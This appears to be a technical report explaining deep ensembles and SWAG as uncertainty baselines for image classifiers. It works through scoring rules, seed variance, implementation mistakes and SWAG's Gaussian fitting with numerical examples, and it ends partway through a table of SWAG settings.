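# Deep ensembles and SWAG as baselines for uncertainty in image classifiers, and the effect of seed variance on comparisons

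## Predictive uncertainty, its scores and the random seed

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, and it normally gives each class a probability. Research on predictive uncertainty is about how far those probabilities can be trusted, for instance whether answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Two methods are the usual baselines. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks independently from different random starts and averaging their probabilities, a method called deep ensembles. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, introduced SWA-Gaussian, or SWAG. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network)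 that one network passes through late in training, then draws new sets of weights from that Gaussian and averages their predictions.

Anyone who proposes a new method is expected to compare it with deep ensembles, SWAG or both, usually in a table. Suppose the table gives the new method a negative log-likelihood (NLL) 0.004 lower than that of a deep ensemble, where lower is better. Whether the new method is better depends on what 0.004 amounts to in probabilities, and on how much the ensemble's NLL would change if it were retrained with different random seeds. Published gaps can be narrow. On one standard dataset, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports an NLL of 0.951 for its new method and 0.960 for an ordinary network with a one-number correction to its confidence. A deep ensemble does better than both but needs five times as much training.

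### Datasets and networks

Most such tables use three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship and frog, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

ResNets and WideResNets recur in this report. A ResNet is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks trainable. The number in a name such as ResNet-110 is the number of layers. A WideResNet has fewer layers with more channels in each. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

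### From outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting list of probabilities is the predictive distribution for that image, and its largest entry is the classifier's confidence. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling the logits keeps the ranking of the classes the same but raises the top probability to 0.98.

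That arithmetic explains much overconfidence. Training minimises NLL on the training images, so once a large network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower its loss by making the logits larger. The inflated confidence carries over to test images, where the network makes far more mistakes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect on CIFAR-100. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse.

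Not all newer networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found several recent families both more accurate and better calibrated than those Guo and colleagues had studied. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three heavily pretrained designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. Comparisons with SWAG and deep ensembles still rely on ResNets and WideResNets trained from scratch, which are usually criticized as overconfident, so their results may not carry over to large pretrained models.

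### The scores

Accuracy is the share of test images whose most probable class is the true one. It does not depend on the rest of the predictive distribution, so a classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on every test image has the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99.

NLL looks at the probability given to the true class. For N test images it is

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p(true class)

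If a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the true classes of three images, the negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.609, with a mean of 0.742. The third image accounts for 72% of the total. Guo and colleagues write NLL as a sum over the images, while other papers report the average log-likelihood or the expected log predictive density (ELPD), which have the opposite sign, so higher is better.

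An NLL is easier to interpret as exp(−NLL), the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true classes, which is 0.476 here. Lowering NLL by 0.004 multiplies this mean by 1.004, raising it to 0.478, so the gap in the imagined table is a very small average improvement per image. The gap may also come from a handful of images. On a test set of 10,000 images, a difference of 0.004 is 40 units of log-probability in total, and three images whose true-class probability drops from 0.9 to one in a million would account for all of it.

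NLL is useful because it rewards a classifier for predicting the true probabilities. Suppose that certain blurry images show a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on all of them has an expected NLL of 0.611, which is the lowest possible, and one that gives 0.9 has 0.765. A score whose expected value is best only when the prediction matches the true distribution is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that accuracy is not strictly proper, because both classifiers answer "cat" every time and are right 70% of the time.

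The Brier score is also proper. For each image, it sums the squared differences between the predicted class probabilities and the truth (one for the true class, zero for the rest), and then averages over images. With three classes and the leftover probability split evenly, the three images above score 0.015, 0.24 and 0.96, a mean of 0.405. The main practical difference from NLL is that very bad predictions have a limited effect, because no single image can add more than 2 to the sum. If the third image's true class had received 0.0001 instead of 0.2, the NLL would have risen from 0.742 to 3.28, but the Brier score only from 0.405 to 0.585. Some papers, including Lakshminarayanan and colleagues', also divide the Brier score by the number of classes. A Brier score of 0.355 on CIFAR-100 must therefore be undivided, because the highest possible score after division is 0.02.

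Calibration is a narrower matter, the match between confidence and accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test images into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the images:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 800 of 1,000 images fall in a bin with average confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.95, and the other 200 in a bin with average confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.63. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.03. The first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident, and the absolute value stops their gaps from cancelling. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and it can be near zero for a useless classifier that gives every class the same probability.

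The scores so far concern in-distribution images, which are test images from the same source as the training data. In use, a classifier also receives images from other sources, and ideally its confidence drops on them. Researchers test this by mixing in images from a second dataset, for example by giving a network trained on CIFAR-10 both the CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Each image gets an uncertainty value. The simplest is based only on the largest softmax probability, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes it as the standard reference point. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is then the chance that a random out-of-distribution image has a higher uncertainty than a random in-distribution one. If three in-distribution images have confidences of 0.99, 0.9 and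 0.6 and two out-of-distribution images have 0.8 and 0.5, the out-of-distribution image has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is also used to measure how well a model flags its own mistakes, but in that role it cannot be used to rank two models, because each makes different mistakes.

### The Bayesian model average

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, which Bayesian papers call a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate and which can more plainly be called a single network. Many different weight settings fit the training images about equally well but give different predictions on other images, and a single network doesn't show how much those predictions differ.

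Bayesian statistics handles this with a distribution over weights. Before training there is a prior p(θ) over the weights θ, which in practice usually amounts to the weight decay that keeps weights small. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood of the training data D to give the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

A prediction for a new image x then averages over all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average. The full integral is out of reach for a network with millions of weights, so in practice researchers draw S weight settings θ₁, …, θ_S from some approximation to the posterior and average their softmax outputs:

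p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, θₛ)

Comparisons commonly include several approximations to the posterior over a network's weights. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout switches off random units of the network at test time and averages the predictions from many passes. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around a single trained network, with a width set by how sharply the loss curves there. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and trains the parameters to bring the distribution as close to the posterior as the family allows. Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) adds noise to the training updates so that the weights visited along the way act as samples from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also generates samples, but computes each step from the whole training set. It is the reference method, but few people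 have the computing power to run it. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which some chains took more than 60 million passes through the data.

SWAG approximates the posterior over network weights with a Gaussian. Deep ensembles came from outside the Bayesian tradition, but they also average predictions over networks, and Jordahn and colleagues treat an ensemble as a crude posterior that puts equal weight on a few points and none anywhere else. Both baselines and most of their rivals therefore average softmax outputs, and differ in how they obtain the network weights. NLL, Brier score, ECE and AUROC are computed from that average just as they are from a single network's output.

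### Seeds, replicates and spread

A training program draws a network's initial weights at random, shuffles the order of the images, and randomly alters the images, for example by shifting or mirroring them (data augmentation). A seed is the number that starts the random number generator behind these choices, so the same seed produces the same draws. SWAG and MC dropout also need random draws at test time, and careful researchers fix the seed for those too.

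Training with the same random seed does not guarantee identical results. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of adding, and some operations on a graphics processor (GPU) add their terms in whatever order the parallel threads finish. Training magnifies these differences over thousands of steps, so two runs with the same seed can end with different weights, particularly on different hardware or software versions. Deep learning libraries offer deterministic versions of many operations, but these are usually slower.

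A replicate is one complete repetition of a method with new randomness. For a single network, that means one more training run. For a deep ensemble, it means training a whole new ensemble, so five replicates of a five-member ensemble take 25 training runs. The scores of the five members within one ensemble do not count as replicates of the ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues trained 30 networks per setting and built 30 ensembles of each size by drawing combinations from that pool. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but any two of their 20-member ensembles share at least ten networks, so they will be more alike than separately trained ensembles would be.

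Replicates of the same method get different scores, and this variation is called seed noise. The usual measure is the standard deviation. For n replicates, it is calculated by summing the squared differences from the mean, dividing by n − 1, and taking the square root. Suppose five replicates of a deep ensemble reach NLLs of 0.161, 0.158, 0.164, 0.160 and 0.157. The mean is 0.160 and the standard deviation is 0.0027. The best and worst replicates differ by 0.007 through chance alone. If a rival method trained once reaches an NLL of 0.156, its 0.004 advantage over the ensemble's mean is very little evidence that it is better.

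A score from one training run is one draw from a distribution, and the spread of that distribution varies by method and by score. On one out-of-distribution test for CIFAR-10, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.006 for SWAG and 0.001 for a deep ensemble. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much larger variation when it repeated small regression experiments 50 times. In one case, a single run had a 5.9% chance of landing within 10% of the average over the repetitions. Because these were regression experiments with at most 2,000 examples, and each repetition also drew a fresh training set, the 5.9% figure is no guide to CIFAR-10.

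The standard error measures the uncertainty in the mean of n replicates and equals the standard deviation of the individual replicates divided by √n. In the example, it is 0.0027 / √5 = 0.0012. Adding replicates shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

Papers use the same ± sign for standard deviations and for multiples of the standard error. For its results on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports the standard deviation over three seeds. Jordahn and colleagues report two standard errors. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval from five runs, which extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean. Under these three conventions, the five ensemble scores above would appear as 0.160 ± 0.0027, ± 0.0024 and ± 0.0034, respectively. With 30 replicates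 of the same spread, two standard errors would be only ± 0.0010.

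## Training a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble is ordinary training done several times over. For an image classifier, the procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues comes to four steps:

1. Use a proper scoring rule as the training loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the NLL on the training images, so most users have nothing to change.
2. Create M networks with the same architecture and give each its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
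3. Train every network on the whole training set, shuffling the images separately for each. The networks exchange nothing during training, so they can run in parallel on different machines.
4. At test time, run the image through all M networks and average their softmax probabilities with equal weights:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

Here θₘ stands for the weights of network m.

The choice of loss matters because the spread between networks is a poor measure of uncertainty on its own. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed this on a regression problem, predicting the release year of songs. They trained five networks on squared error, which does not train a network to estimate uncertainty, and built prediction intervals from the spread of their predictions. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the test values contained only 20%. Networks trained with the NLL to predict a variance as well were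 far better calibrated.

The original recipe also included adversarial training as an optional step. For each training image, the researchers computed the small change to the pixels that would raise the loss most, then trained on both the original and the altered copy, with the same label. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It helped on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as they added networks.

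Later users have mostly dropped the adversarial step. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) left it out in *Deep Ensembles*, although one of them had co-invented deep ensembles. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which compares methods on optical pulse recordings, uses five networks that differ in their initial weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles without any adversarial step. In a recent paper, "deep ensemble" without further detail almost certainly refers to the version without adversarial training.

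### Why averaging lowers the NLL

On any image, the NLL of the members' averaged probabilities is never above the average of their individual NLLs. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because −ln is convex (its graph curves upwards) and the value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values.

For the logarithm, the proof is short. Let pₘ be the probability that network m gives the true class, and let p̄ be the mean of these M numbers. The straight line x − 1 touches the graph of ln x at x = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so

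ln(pₘ / p̄) ≤ pₘ / p̄ − 1

Now average both sides over the M networks. The right-hand side becomes 1 − 1 = 0, because the pₘ average to p̄. That leaves

−ln p̄ ≤ (1/M) Σ (−ln pₘ)

The two sides are equal only when all the networks give the true class the same probability. Since the inequality holds for each image, it holds for the mean over a test set. *JUCAL* (2026) offers the same inequality as a mathematical justification for deep ensembles, and *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasts, extends it to other proper scores. The inequality also holds for the Brier score because squared differences are convex too.

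An ensemble's NLL is its members' average NLL minus a term that grows with their disagreement. Suppose three networks give the true class of an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their NLLs are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.034. The averaged probability is 0.5, and its NLL is 0.693. This is 0.341 lower than the mean, and nearly all of the reduction comes from softening the third network's large error. If the three probabilities were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the ensemble's NLL would still be 0.693, but the members' mean NLL would be 0.707, so averaging would reduce it by only 0.014.

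The guarantee only compares the ensemble with its average member, and on this image the best member, at 0.105, does much better than the ensemble. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. If two networks give the true class a probability of 0.51 in a two-class problem and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong even though two of its three members are right. It doesn't cover calibration either. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, which helps if they are overconfident but does harm if they are already underconfident. Hekler and colleagues tested pretrained networks that were underconfident, although temperature scaling can correct for that.

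### Why independent starts help

The guarantee is of little use if the networks all make the same predictions. They need to make different predictions while each remains accurate. Starting each network from random weights achieves both, and the usual explanation involves the shape of the training loss. As a function of the weights, the loss has many separate low regions, called basins or modes, and training from a random starting point ends in one of them.

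Fort and colleagues tested whether different basins hold different classifiers. They compared predictions as well as weights, because renumbering a network's hidden units can greatly change its weights without changing its predictions. On CIFAR-10 they trained three convolutional networks, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and measured how often two sets of weights gave different labels to the same image. Successive checkpoints from one training run mostly agreed, while the final networks from runs with different initial weights disagreed much more.

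They then compared independent runs with four methods that use little extra compute to get many networks from one: stepping away from the trained weights in random directions, applying dropout, and sampling from either of two Gaussians fitted to the weights of the last training steps. One Gaussian treated every weight separately, similar to the simplest form of SWAG. The other was low-rank and kept only a few main directions of variation. They plotted each sampled network's accuracy against its disagreement with the original, dividing the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate because inaccurate networks disagree more just by making random errors. At any given accuracy, independently trained networks disagreed more than those from any of the four methods. The pattern held on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, and the gap widened with harder data and stronger networks.

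Fort and colleagues also drew five networks by each method, all trained on CIFAR-10, and tested them on images from outside the training distribution, the house numbers in SVHN. They measured the networks' disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which adds up how far each network's predictive distribution is from the average of the five and is zero when they all agree.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
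|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one run | 0.087 |
| Separate Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed about eleven times as much as samples from the simplest Gaussian. On out-of-distribution images like these, disagreement is welcome.

The high barriers that accounts of this work often describe between basins lie along the straight line between two solutions. Earlier research had found curved paths of low loss connecting every pair of solutions tested, and Fort and colleagues confirmed this. Predictions changed along those paths even though the loss barely did. The end points are therefore different classifiers, which is what matters for an ensemble, whether or not a barrier separates them.

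They also varied the initial weights and the order of the images separately, since a seed controls both. Changing only the weights produced more disagreement than changing only the order, and changing both produced the most.

#### Why resampling the data hurt

Bagging, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each network on its own bootstrap sample. The sample is the same size as the training set and is drawn from it at random with replacement, so some images appear several times and others never. For a training set of n images, the chance that a particular image is missing is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37 when n is large. Each network therefore trains on only about 63% of the distinct images, or about 31,600 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

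Bagging makes sense for models that always reach the same solution from the same data, since the ensemble members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks already differ because of their random initializations, so bagging weakens each one while adding little variety. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore trained every network on the full training set. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that a bagged ensemble can perform worse than a single network trained on all the data.

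### The 2017 experiments

The original classification experiments were modest by present standards. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a small fully connected network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and a convolutional network on SVHN. They mainly compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, using a dropout rate of 0.1 in the MNIST network. They had also tried 0.5, which did worse. Ensembles beat dropout on both datasets, and on MNIST by a wide margin in error, NLL and Brier score. They published these comparisons as curves.

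Their results include figures for dropout only for regression, on ten small datasets. The five-network ensemble had the lower mean NLL on eight of the ten. Some gaps were large, such as 1.38 against 1.99 on a dataset about building energy use, and others were well within the noise, such as 2.41 ± 0.25 against 2.46 ± 0.25 on Boston house prices. Dropout had the lower root mean squared error, which ignores the predicted uncertainty, on eight of the ten. The dropout figures came from the paper that introduced the method, so the two sets of networks differed in who trained them as well as in method.

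For ImageNet the researchers trained a large convolutional network called Inception up to ten times, without adversarial training and without a dropout comparison. The results show what each extra network buys:

| Networks averaged | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
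| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Going from one network to five lowers the NLL by 0.150, and going from five to ten lowers it by only another 0.020. These figures have no error bars.

In the last experiments, the researchers tested classifiers on unfamiliar images. They trained on MNIST digits and tested on letters, trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on the rest of ImageNet. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a classifier puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On the letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as they added networks, but Monte Carlo dropout still put nearly all its probability on a single digit for some letters.

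### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" argues that a deep ensemble differs from a Bayesian model average, which assumes that one setting of the weights is right and averages over many only because the right one is unknown. An ensemble combines networks to get predictions that none of them could make alone, so it may do better when no single setting is right.

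Others, including Jordahn and colleagues, interpret the ensemble as a posterior made of M equally weighted spikes. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, analyzed regression, where the spikes sit on the posterior peaks that training with weight decay finds. They call this approximation crude because the spikes, unlike real peaks, have no width. They proposed replacing each spike with a narrow Gaussian, which raises the estimated uncertainty.

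A second weakness is the weighting of the spikes. The true posterior weights each region by its probability, whereas an ensemble weights it by how often training ends there. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* notes that ensembles do not converge to the true posterior however large they grow, and Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, likewise treats them as an implicit Bayesian average with no guarantee of covering the posterior.

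*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim on the Bayesian side, that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging. Empirical Bayes means learning the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. The paper allows the prior to take any form and chooses one under which the training data are most probable. Such a prior puts all its weight on networks that reach the maximum likelihood, and an ensemble of perfectly trained networks is one example. Bayes' rule then multiplies every network's prior weight by the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior, and averaging over the ensemble is averaging over an exact posterior.

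The proof is sound, but it explains less than the title suggests. It assumes that every member reaches the global maximum of the likelihood, which weight decay and a finite training schedule prevent. A single spike on one perfectly trained network also meets the proof's conditions, so that network is an exact Bayesian average too. The proof therefore can't explain why five networks are better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong.

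In the frequentist reading, epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction would change if the whole procedure were repeated. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) splits this variation into a part due to which training images were drawn and a part due to the random seed. Its measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. For a two-class problem where three members give one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the measure is 0.693 − 0.448 = 0.245. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same images, so it can capture only the part due to the seed.

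To see how much this leaves out, they trained 25 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and another 25 on each of 25 randomly reweighted versions of the training set, for 650 networks in all. They repeated the design on three other tasks, with ensembles of ten for ImageNet.

| Task | Data part, relative to seed part | Ensemble's estimate, relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 |
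| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The figures are slopes of lines fitted over the test examples. The ensemble misses little of the uncertainty on CIFAR-10, but on the small medical dataset the part it misses is two thirds as large as the part it captures. Jain and Bates also prove that their combined measure approaches the Bayesian one as the training set grows. The proof assumes a correctly specified model whose parameters can be determined from the data, which they concede is doubtful for neural networks.

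Adding members to a deep ensemble does not capture the uncertainty that comes from the training set. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) models the variance of an ensemble's prediction as a data term plus a seed term divided by M, the number of members. Only the seed term shrinks as M grows, because all the members share whatever error the training set introduced. Calling an ensemble Bayesian does not affect its benchmark scores, but the label matters when researchers judge a method by how closely it matches an ensemble, because they are then using the ensemble as a substitute for a posterior that it may not resemble.

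### Mistakes and how they show

The easiest mistake is to start all the members from the same weights. This happens when the training script sets the same seed for every member, or when someone branches all the members off one partly trained network to save time. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work showing that runs that branch from one network after some point early in training, and differ only in shuffling and data augmentation, stay in the same basin. Fort and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in networks collected from one long run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. On both CIFAR datasets, these networks were less diverse than independently trained ones.

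A shared start shows up as an ensemble that scores hardly better than its average member. Its members also agree on the label of nearly every image. Fort and colleagues give a formula for the ceiling. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b whose errors are unrelated would disagree on a share

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

of the images, where C is the number of classes. For two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes, this is 18.9%. Real networks fall short of the ceiling even when they are independent, so the best yardstick is a pair known to have separate seeds. Repeated seeds can be hard to spot on a GPU, where rounding still makes the members slightly different. On a TPU, Google's own type of chip, Fort and colleagues found that such runs gave identical networks, and the "ensemble" would match a single network to the last digit.

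Undertrained members are harder to notice because they make ensembling look good. Someone with the budget for one 200-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through the training set) might train five networks for 40 epochs each. Weaker networks disagree more, so the gap between the average member and the ensemble grows. Disagreement can reach 35.6% at 80% accuracy, almost twice the maximum at 90%, but much of the extra disagreement is just error. Training one network on the full schedule and comparing it with the average member can reveal the problem. If the members are clearly worse, the ensemble is not the baseline described in the original recipe, and beating it means little.

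Another error is to average logits and report the result as averaged probabilities. For example, if three networks in a two-class problem give one class probabilities of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean probability is 0.73. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives 0.86, because a very confident network has more influence on the average of the logits. This lowers the NLL from 0.315 to 0.153 if the class is correct, and raises it from 1.309 to 1.955 if it isn't. Jensen's inequality holds for averaged logits as well, so an NLL below the members' average does not prove that the code is right, but recomputing the prediction for one image by hand does.

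A related mistake is to score the ensemble by averaging its members' log-probabilities or NLLs. For the image whose true class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 from the three members, this gives an NLL of 1.034 instead of the correct 0.693, so the score shows none of the benefit of ensembling. An ensemble NLL exactly equal to the average of its members' NLLs is a sign of this mistake.

Finally, M can be too small. In the ImageNet results, the NLL is roughly a constant plus a term proportional to 1/M. A curve of that form through the first two rows of the table, 0.775 + 0.184/M, predicts 0.812 for five networks and 0.793 for ten. The measured values were 0.809 and 0.789. By this formula, two networks get half of the gain over a single network that an unlimited number would give, five get 80% and ten get 90%. A new method with an NLL of 0.85 would have beaten the ensemble of two and lost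 to the ensemble of three. Someone who has trained five networks can also evaluate ensembles of the first one, two, three and four without further training. If the NLL is still falling steeply at five, the baseline needs more networks.

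## Fitting and sampling SWAG

SWAG needs only one training run to fit its Gaussian. The mean of the Gaussian comes from stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* to raise accuracy with little extra computation.

### Averaging the visited weights

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images, scaled by the learning rate. An ordinary schedule lowers the learning rate in stages so that the weights settle towards the end of training. SWA leaves this schedule early, after about 75% of the planned epochs in most of the CIFAR experiments, and holds the learning rate constant at a fairly high value, so the weights keep moving. It then averages the weights from the end of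 each of these epochs into one network.

Averaging the weights of networks saved during SGD training can produce a network far more accurate than any of them. Izmailov and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 from scratch at a fixed learning rate of 0.05 and averaged the weights from epoch 140 to epoch 300. The individual networks were about 65% accurate, and the averaged network reached 81.7%. Geometry explains much of this gain. If each of a million weights is off its best value by about 0.01 in a random direction, the network is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 away from the best weights, and nearly every network SGD visits is at that same distance. SGD therefore stays around the best weights without reaching them. Averaging n independent networks divides each weight's error by √n, which brings the result closer to the best weights.

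Starting from a partly trained network gives a smaller but more typical gain. On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet from 78.5% to 79.8% in the same number of epochs, and to 80.4% in 1.5 times as many.

### From the average to a Gaussian

Maddox and colleagues kept SWA's training and added a record of how the weights move around their average:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, for all or most of the usual schedule.
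2. Continue with SGD and weight decay at a constant learning rate.
3. At the end of each epoch, update two running averages for every weight, one of its value and one of its square.
4. Subtract the new running mean from the current weights. The result is a vector of deviations with one entry per weight. Keep the last R of these vectors and discard older ones.

After T epochs, with θᵢ for the weights at the end of epoch i, the three ingredients are

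θ_SWA = (1/T) Σ θᵢ

Σ_diag = (1/T) Σ θᵢ² − θ_SWA²

Σ_low-rank = (1/(R − 1)) V Vᵀ

The squares apply to each weight separately, and V is the table whose R columns are the stored deviations. Σ_diag holds one variance per weight and no covariances. SWAG's approximate posterior is the Gaussian with mean θ_SWA and covariance ½ Σ_diag + ½ Σ_low-rank. (The published pseudocode also counts the starting weights as a first copy. The formulas leave them out.)

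Suppose one weight visits 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4 over four epochs.

| Epoch | Weight | Running mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The final mean is 1.1. The squares are 1.00, 1.44, 0.64 and 1.96, with a mean of 1.26, so the diagonal variance is 1.26 − 1.1² = 0.05. When a weight near 1 has a variance of 10⁻⁸, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is too imprecise to compute this difference. Rounding can make the result negative, so programs replace negative values with zero or a tiny positive number.

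The low-rank part uses the last column, where the squared deviations add up to 0.14. With R = 4, dividing by R − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 0.047. This is close to the diagonal variance of 0.05 because both terms measure the same movement. Adding them would count that movement twice and give 0.097, so SWAG halves the sum, which gives 0.048.

The low-rank term records which weights move together. Suppose a second weight visits 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.6, going down whenever the first goes up. Its diagonal variance is also 0.05, and the diagonal term alone would draw the two weights independently. Their deviations have opposite signs, so the low-rank term gives them a covariance of −0.047. SWAG halves this covariance too, and the diagonal term adds none, so the fitted Gaussian has a correlation of about −0.48, whereas the visited weights had −1. SWAG therefore gets the variance of each weight about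 right but weakens the correlations between weights.

With millions of weights, the correlations between them matter a great deal. Suppose SGD moves a network back and forth along one direction that involves a million weights equally, with variance 1 along that direction. Each weight then has a variance of one millionth. If a diagonal Gaussian draws the weights independently, their small moves mostly cancel, and the variance along the original direction is also just one millionth. SWAG's low-rank term keeps half of the original variance. Maddox and colleagues found that in a real network, too, the diagonal Gaussian had almost no variance along the main directions in which SGD had moved.

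### Drawing a network

To draw a new set of weights, the program needs two sets of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The first, z₁, has one number per weight. The second, z₂, has only R numbers, which all the weights share:

θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(R − 1))) V z₂

For the example weight, the sampled value is 1.1 + 0.158 z₁ plus 0.041, −0.082 and 0.122 times the last three numbers in z₂. The second weight has its own z₁ but uses the same z₂ with the signs reversed, so the two weights are correlated. The program repeats the draw S times, runs the test images through each network and averages the softmax probabilities.

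The formula avoids building the full covariance matrix, which would have more than 10¹⁵ entries for a WRN-28-10 with about 36 million weights. SWAG instead stores R + 2 copies of the network, most of which can stay off the GPU. At R = 20 that is 22 copies, still more than the five in a five-member deep ensemble. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), SWAG at rank 20 stored 208 million numbers, compared with 1.5 million for the compact posterior the paper proposes.

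### Choosing the settings

The settings in use differ more than the name SWAG suggests.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Copies recorded | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddox and colleagues, CIFAR | 0.01 or 0.05 | 140 | 20 | 30 |
| Maddox and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.001 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Jordahn and colleagues, most networks | tuned | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Jordahn and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | tuned | 25 | 25 | 200 |

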